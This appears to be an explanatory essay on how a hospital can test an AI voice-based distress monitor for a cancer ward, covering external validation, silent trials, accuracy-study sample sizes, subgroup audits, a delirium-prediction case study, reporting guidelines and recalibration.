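Suppose a company offers a hospital a distress monitor for its cancer ward. Each morning the patient talks to a tablet for a minute, and if the software's score is above a threshold, a nurse gets an alert and goes to talk to the patient. The hospital has to find out whether the monitor works on this ward, and then whether using it helps patients. A sensible plan starts with the tests that are cheap and can't hurt anyone.

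In this example, a patient counts as distressed if she says so in a short structured interview that day with a psychologist who hasn't seen the software's output. A failed recording counts as "no alert" because the nurse wouldn't receive one. The limits in the last column are examples. A real hospital would agree on its own limits with nurses and patients before it had any results.

| Stage | Patients | Who sees the output | Stop if |
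|---|---|---|---|
| External cohort | Inpatients at a hospital that supplied no training data | Researchers | The lower confidence limit for the AUC is below 0.70, or the software does no better than one question from a nurse |
| Silent running | Everyone who agrees to take part, for two or three months | Researchers | More than 15% of recordings fail, or there are more than 10 alerts a day |
| Accuracy study | New patients, in order of admission | Nobody, until the last interview | The lower confidence limit for sensitivity is below 70% |
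| Trial | Patients on several wards | Nurses, for half the patients | Distress at discharge is no lower with alerts |
| After deployment | Everyone, with interviews for a random sample | Nurses | Alerts or failed recordings leave their agreed range |

### A frozen model on an external cohort

The developer or another hospital can run the external validation, often on recordings it already has, if the patients were also interviewed at the time. The developer must freeze every step between the microphone and the alert, including the noise filter and the threshold. If it adjusts any of them after seeing the results, the external cohort becomes training data. The simplest safeguard is for the developer to hand over the model's scores before it sees the interview results.

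*A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* cites a review of deep-learning studies with external validation, in which most models did worse on the external data and almost a quarter of the studies reported a drop of more than 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* adds that calibration is more likely to worsen than ranking, so the hospital should ask for calibration results as well as an AUC.

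Comparing the model with a nurse's question belongs at this stage because it can end the project at little expense. Menne and colleagues' speech model in Oldenburg predicted no better than age, sex and education, and a questionnaire did better than both. If asking "How distressed are you today, from 0 to 10?" works as well as the software, the ward needs the software only when staff have no time to ask.

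A good result means that the software can detect distress in some patients who were not in its development data, but it is little evidence of whether the software can do so on a particular ward, using that ward's tablets and near its infusion pumps.

### Silent running

In silent running, also called shadow mode, the software scores real patients as they arrive but staff don't see the output. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* defines it as prospective testing in the intended setting that doesn't affect patient care.

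In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) describe a model they built to predict from ultrasound images which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. Its AUC was 0.90 on a random fifth of the original data. When they ran it silently in their Toronto clinic from August to December 2020, the AUC was 0.50 and the model flagged every kidney.

The researchers first suspected that differences in the patients explained the poor performance, because the new infants were younger than those in the original data and more often had the blockage on the right side. Giving the model each infant's age and the affected side raised the AUC only to 0.51. They then noticed that the original images were JPEG files, while many of the new ones were PNG files. Converting the new images to JPEG raised the AUC to about 0.85. A voice monitor could fail in a similar way if the ward's tablets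 compressed sound differently from the phones used to collect the training data.

Kwong and colleagues had set the threshold in advance to catch 90% of the blocked kidneys. After the repair it caught 98% but cleared only 32% of the others, so it still needed work. They retrained the model on both sets of images and ran it silently again on new patients, where it had an AUC of 0.91 and a specificity of 54%. The second run matters most because they had used the first to find the fault.

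Alert counts and failure rates don't depend on a reference standard, so the hospital can measure them in every patient without interviews. If 10% of the patients on a 25-bed ward are distressed and the monitor has a sensitivity and specificity of 80%, it will raise 2 correct alerts and 4.5 false ones on an average day. If each alert takes ten minutes, nurses will spend just over an hour a day responding. Before any nurse has to respond to alerts, the ward's manager can decide whether she can spare that time.

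The hospital should still interview a sample of patients, mainly to catch a failure as complete as the one in Toronto. A psychologist who finds a patient in serious distress has to tell the ward, even if the study plan requires hiding results. This won't bias the accuracy figures as long as the recording was made first.

Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that the scoping review found no clear guidelines for silent trials and wide variation in how hospitals run them and what they measure. A buyer who is told that a model has been through a silent trial should therefore ask how many patients had a reference-standard result and whether anyone changed the software during the trial.

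### How many patients an accuracy study needs

The accuracy study repeats silent running with a finished version of the software and new patients, all of whom are interviewed. The hospital may have changed the threshold after silent running, but it has to keep it fixed during this study.

Studies described as prospective often have not run a fixed model on arriving patients. Muntean-Codrea and colleagues counted an evaluation as having prospective data if researchers had collected the recordings and clinical assessments together under a plan, even if the model was built afterwards. They rated 11% of the evaluations as highly ready for clinical use, although none had tested a fixed model on patients as they arrived.

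The sample size depends on how precisely the hospital wants to know the sensitivity. For a 95% confidence interval, the number of distressed patients it needs is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the expected sensitivity and d is the margin of error. To estimate a sensitivity of 80% to within 5 percentage points, n = 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or 246. If 10% of patients are distressed, the hospital has to enrol about 2,460 people to find them. Specificity comes almost free, because the other 2,214 patients pin it down to within 2 points.

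With 25 beds and an average stay of five days, the ward admits about 1,800 patients a year, so if half agree to take part, the study will take nearly three years. To shorten it, the hospital could add other wards or hospitals, or accept a margin of error of 10 percentage points. The wider margin needs only a quarter as many people: 62 distressed patients, or 620 enrolled, in about eight months. But a sensitivity of 80% would then have a lower limit of about 70%, so even a fairly good monitor could easily trigger the stopping rule.

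The figure of 246 assumes one recording per patient. Recordings of one patient on four mornings resemble each other, so they carry less information than recordings of four patients. The design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, adjusts for this, where m is the number of recordings per patient and ρ is the correlation between results from the same patient's recordings. With four recordings per patient and a ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 2.5, so the study needs 615 recordings of distress (246 × 2.5), from about 154 patients.

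Interviews are the expensive part, but interviewing only the patients whom the software flags would give the positive predictive value and not the sensitivity, because nobody would find the missed cases. A compromise is to interview every flagged patient and a random quarter of the rest. With 2,460 patients and a sensitivity and specificity of 80%, the software would flag about 640, of whom 197 were distressed, and miss 49 other distressed patients. Interviewing a quarter of the 1,820 unflagged patients would find about 12 of the 49, and the researchers would multiply by four to estimate the total missed. This cuts interviews from 2,460 to about 1,100. However, the researchers could easily find 6 or 19 missed cases instead of 12, so the interval for sensitivity would run from roughly 72% to 90%.

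Failed recordings can substantially reduce the share of distress a monitor detects. If 31% of recordings failed, as Kintsugi's did, and they failed at the same rate in distressed patients, a monitor that detected 80% of distress in usable recordings would detect 55% on the ward. The study should report both detection rates and how many of the patients with failed recordings were distressed.

### Auditing subgroups

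Each subgroup needs its own sample size calculation. Estimating sensitivity to within 5 points in both men and women takes 246 distressed patients of each sex, which means enrolling about 4,920 people if the ward has equal numbers of both and distress is equally common. Reaching the same precision for a group that makes up 15% of patients means enrolling about 16,400. Even with 246 distressed patients in each of two groups, the estimated difference in sensitivity between them has a margin of error of about 7 points. A study needs about 290 distressed patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap between sensitivities of 80% and 70%.

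Kwong and colleagues' audit shows how small subgroups can make sensitivity estimates misleading. They report a sensitivity above 90% in every subgroup with blocked kidneys and take this as support for the model's safety. For girls, sensitivity was 100%, with a confidence interval from 100% to 100%, but the test set contained only six blocked kidneys from girls. Because the model detected all six, resampling them will always give an interval from 100% to 100%, while an exact interval runs from 54% to 100%. The 100% sensitivity for infants with swelling on both sides is based on a single kidney.

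A hospital can't audit every group at this precision, so it should choose beforehand a few that it has reason to worry about. On a cancer ward, I would expect these to include people who are not speaking their first language, people whose treatment has made them hoarse, and men, because Kintsugi Voice missed many more depressed men than women.

For other groups, it can publish the raw counts so readers can see how little they establish. Failure rates are easier to audit because they include all patients, not just the distressed ones. With 369 patients in a group (15% of 2,460), a failure rate of 10% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points.

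### A delirium model at a second hospital

A model at two New York hospitals has been through several of these stages. It predicts delirium, a sudden confusion that can come with physical illness. The model uses medical records and clinical notes rather than voices or faces, and delirium is not an emotion, but staff use the model much as the cancer ward would use its monitor, to decide which patients to check.

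*Machine Learning Multimodal Model for Delirium Risk Stratification* (Friedman, Parchure and colleagues, 2025) describes a model used at Mount Sinai Hospital. Since February 2023, the model has scored every patient aged 60 or over outside intensive care each day. Trained assessors prioritize patients who score 0.55 or more, and diagnose delirium with the Confusion Assessment Method (CAM), a structured bedside assessment. Over 13 months and 19,615 admissions, the model had an AUC of 0.94, a sensitivity of 83%, a specificity of 90% and a positive predictive value of 19%.

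The hospital's parent organisation then ran the model without retraining at a second hospital, Mount Sinai Morningside. *AI Delirium Model Survives External Hospital Testing* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the results, which appeared in JAMA Network Open. The AUC was 0.91 and the positive predictive value 25.9%, so there were about three false alarms for every correct one. Morningside's patients were older and differed in ethnicity, diagnosis and rates of dementia. Yesil takes the result as proof that such models can keep their accuracy elsewhere without local tuning. One sister hospital is weak evidence for that, because hospitals in the same system probably share record software, forms and staff training.

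Yesil also warns that so many false alarms could exhaust nurses. The burden depends on what staff did before. At Mount Sinai, the delirium team used to assess every eligible patient, and more than 95% of them did not have delirium, so being wrong about four in five flagged patients is an improvement. At a hospital with no screening programme, each assessment of a flagged patient would be extra work.

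The researchers seem to have counted every patient without an assessment as free of delirium, which weakens the accuracy figures. A sensitivity of 83%, a specificity of 90% and a predictive value of 19% together imply that about 2.7% of patients had delirium, or roughly 530 of the 19,615. That is close to the 519 cases that assessors found among the 3,031 patients they tested with the CAM in the same 13 months.

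If so, a patient with a low score whose delirium nobody noticed is counted as a correct prediction. When the team assessed everyone, in 2018 and 2019, 4.6% had delirium. At that rate, there would have been about 900 cases among the 19,615 patients, and if the model had flagged none of the undiscovered ones, its sensitivity would be 48% instead of 83%. That is close to a worst case, because assessors may not have reached every flagged patient. But the same labelling could help to explain why the AUC rose from 0.82 in the earlier test data, where every patient had a CAM, to 0.94 in live use. The live model's access to more recent notes may also have contributed. If the Morningside study labelled its patients in the same way, the same caution applies to its 0.91.

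Friedman and colleagues define the "detection rate" as the share of assessments that find delirium, so it can rise simply because staff stop assessing low-risk patients. At Morningside it rose from 9.23% to 19.59%. Yesil describes this as catching twice as many cases, but that would follow only if the number of assessments had stayed the same. At Mount Sinai the rate roughly quadrupled, while the number of cases found rose a little under threefold, from 184 to 519. That is still a real gain, with 24% fewer patients assessed.

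The model is further along in testing than most similar models. *Prediction Models for In-Hospital Delirium Using Routinely Collected Electronic Health Record Data* reviewed 29 studies and found that only a minority had tested a model prospectively or in a hospital's workflow.

### A trial of whether alerts help

Even a perfectly accurate monitor does not help a patient if the nurse is too busy to respond. Comparing patients before and after a hospital installs the software is also a poor way to measure its benefit. At Mount Sinai, the median stay of assessed patients rose from 6.8 to 13.1 days after deployment because the model directed assessors to sicker patients, so the two groups were not comparable. The same problem affects the favorable finding that patients on benzodiazepines received lower daily doses, because the share of patients receiving them more than doubled.

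A randomised trial can test whether the alerts reduce patients' distress. The software scores every patient, using the alert threshold from the accuracy study, but nurses see alerts for only a randomly chosen half. At discharge, an interviewer who doesn't know which group a patient was in asks about their distress. The analysis keeps patients in their assigned groups even if their recordings failed. Nurses can't be blinded, and the alerts may make them more watchful with everyone, which would shrink the difference between the groups. Randomising whole wards keeps the alerts from changing care in the comparison group, but it requires many wards.

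A randomised trial of whether alerts reduce distress would need to be very large. Suppose that 10% of patients are distressed, that nurses already notice half of them, that alerts raise this to 80%, and that help relieves the distress of a third of those whom staff notice. The share of patients still distressed at discharge would be 8.3% without alerts and 7.3% with them. A trial would need about 11,300 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. A smaller trial could measure how many distressed patients see the psychologist within a day, which alerts affect more directly, but it would not show whether they felt better. *AI as an intervention* recommends silent trials partly because randomised ones are expensive.

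An analysis of 1,357 AI devices authorised by the FDA found that only three had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness, HealthDay (2026) reports. In *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, Han, Acosta and colleagues found positive main results in 70 of 86 trials. That is encouraging for clinical AI in general, but developers probably run trials of their most promising products, and the finding doesn't show whether seeing a patient's distress score would help nurses.

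### What the guidelines cover

Four similarly named guidelines apply to different parts of this sequence. Three are checklists for reporting a study, and the fourth, PROBAST+AI, is a tool for judging one.

| Guideline | What it covers | Where the hospital would use it |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | Reporting how researchers developed or evaluated a prediction model, including its data, outcome, missing values and performance | The developer's paper and the external cohort |
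| PROBAST+AI | Judging whether a prediction-model study is biased and whether it applies to the reader's patients | Deciding whether to believe that paper |
| STARD-AI | Reporting the accuracy of an AI test against a reference standard | The accuracy study |
| DECIDE-AI | Reporting the first, small-scale use of AI decision support with real clinicians and patients | A pilot between the accuracy study and the trial |

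A study can follow a reporting checklist fully and still be bad, because reporting a sample of 12 people doesn't make it large enough. PROBAST+AI was therefore designed to assess the quality of the study itself. DECIDE-AI covers topics that accuracy studies ignore, and *Beyond Time Saved* lists some of them: changes to the product during use, how staff and software work together, and safety monitoring. On the cancer ward, an observer present for a few weeks of live alerts might find that nurses turn off the tablet's sound at night.

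The choice of reporting guideline affects what readers learn. Friedman and colleagues followed SQUIRE, which is for quality-improvement projects. If they had followed the STARD checklist, which covers how researchers handled patients with no reference-standard result, readers would know what they did about the 16,584 patients without a CAM.

### Checks after deployment

Accuracy becomes harder to measure once nurses act on alerts. If a nurse comforts a patient after an alert, the patient may tell the psychologist an hour later that she is fine, and a correct alert will look false. The psychologist therefore has to see the patient before the nurse does, or ask how the patient felt when she made the recording. The psychologist also has to see randomly chosen patients without alerts, and must not know which patients had alerts.

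A small monthly sample won't reveal much by itself. In the example above, about 2.7% of unflagged patients were distressed, so fifty interviews a month would find one or two of them. If the monitor started missing twice as many, the interviews would find two or three, and the hospital would need a year or more of interviews to be sure of the change. Daily counts of alerts and failed recordings respond much faster. If alerts jump from 6 a day to 15 in the week that the ward gets new tablets, the hospital should go back to silent running, with the output hidden from nurses, until it knows why.

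Someone needs the authority to do that. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found that papers repeatedly call for clear ownership, feedback channels and rules for retiring a model, but contain little evidence of how hospitals monitor, adapt or retire one.

### Recalibration, and why it needs a new test

When a model's probabilities are wrong in a new place, the usual repair is recalibration, which keeps the model's ranking of patients and changes only the probabilities attached to it. The common method is

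log odds (new) = a + b × log odds (old)

where the odds are the probability divided by one minus the probability. Changing *a* moves every prediction up or down, and changing *b* spreads the predictions out or pulls them together. Researchers estimate both from local patients whose true condition they know.

The delirium model's score has to be adjusted before it can be read as a probability. Only about 5% of the patients in the original data had delirium, but Friedman and colleagues trained the model on a sample in which half did, to give it enough cases to learn from. If its scores were accurate in that balanced sample, the odds have to be multiplied by 0.05/0.95 to fit the original data. A score of 0.55 then means a 6% chance of delirium, and a score of 0.90 means 32%. The unadjusted scores do no harm here because the assessors only use them to decide whom to see first, but a doctor who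 took 0.55 as a 55% chance would greatly overestimate the patient's risk.

Recalibration can correct a poorly placed threshold, which would have helped the depression models that gave everyone the same classification, but it can't help a model that ranks patients no better than chance.

Recalibration can also hide a fault. If the ward's tablets cut off the quiet ends of sentences and this raises everyone's score, recalibration will correct the average, but the next software update will make it wrong again. The hospital should look for the cause before recalibrating. In Toronto, changing the file format fixed the problem, and no adjustment of the probabilities would have fixed it.

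After a model has been adjusted, it needs to be tested on new patients. Once researchers have fitted *a* to a group of patients, the average prediction in that group equals the observed rate even if the model is poor. Choosing a threshold and testing it on the same patients creates a similar problem. If a hospital picks the threshold that catches 16 of its 20 distressed patients, the resulting sensitivity of 80% may not hold in new patients. Even if the threshold had been chosen in advance, the 95% confidence interval would run from 56% to 94% with only 20 patients. *External Validation of a Machine Learning Based Delirium Prediction Software* (2022) compared updated and retrained versions of the software for an external hospital, then ran the best ones there for a month on newly admitted patients.

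### Whether one external study is worth having

Some researchers would drop external validation. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue in *All models are local* that patients and data vary so much between hospitals and over time that success at one outside hospital doesn't guarantee success at the next. They want each hospital to test a model on its own patients before using it and regularly afterwards. *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* (2023), the published version of the argument, adds that external validation was meant to be a middle step, followed by studies of whether a deployed model is useful. Because few researchers do those studies, external validation has become the final test by default.

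Much of the case for local testing is right. DAM did fairly well on American interviews but performed at chance against one questionnaire in pregnant women, so a hospital that relied on the interview results would have been misled. In *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) also argue for testing locally, through silent trials.

The usual view is that the right test depends on where the model will be used. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* considers local and silent validation reasonable for a model that one hospital will use on its own patients, and cross-hospital validation particularly important for a model that will be used at other hospitals. A commercial distress monitor is meant for use across hospitals. *From bedside to bench* likewise calls external validation essential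 for any tool used outside the place where it was developed, while accepting that the validation has to be repeated.

A more practical objection to relying on local tests alone is that most wards are too small. The cancer ward would enrol about 90 distressed patients a year, enough to estimate sensitivity to within 8 points, so it could easily miss a fall from 80% one year to 70% the next. Relying on local tests would also mean asking sick people to sit through interviews to test software that might never have worked anywhere. Testing at several outside hospitals first can rule out ineffective products and give some idea of how much performance varies between hospitals. A fairly short local check would be justified if sensitivity ranged from 75% to 82% across six hospitals, but with a range of 45% to 90% the ward would have to rely almost entirely on its own results.
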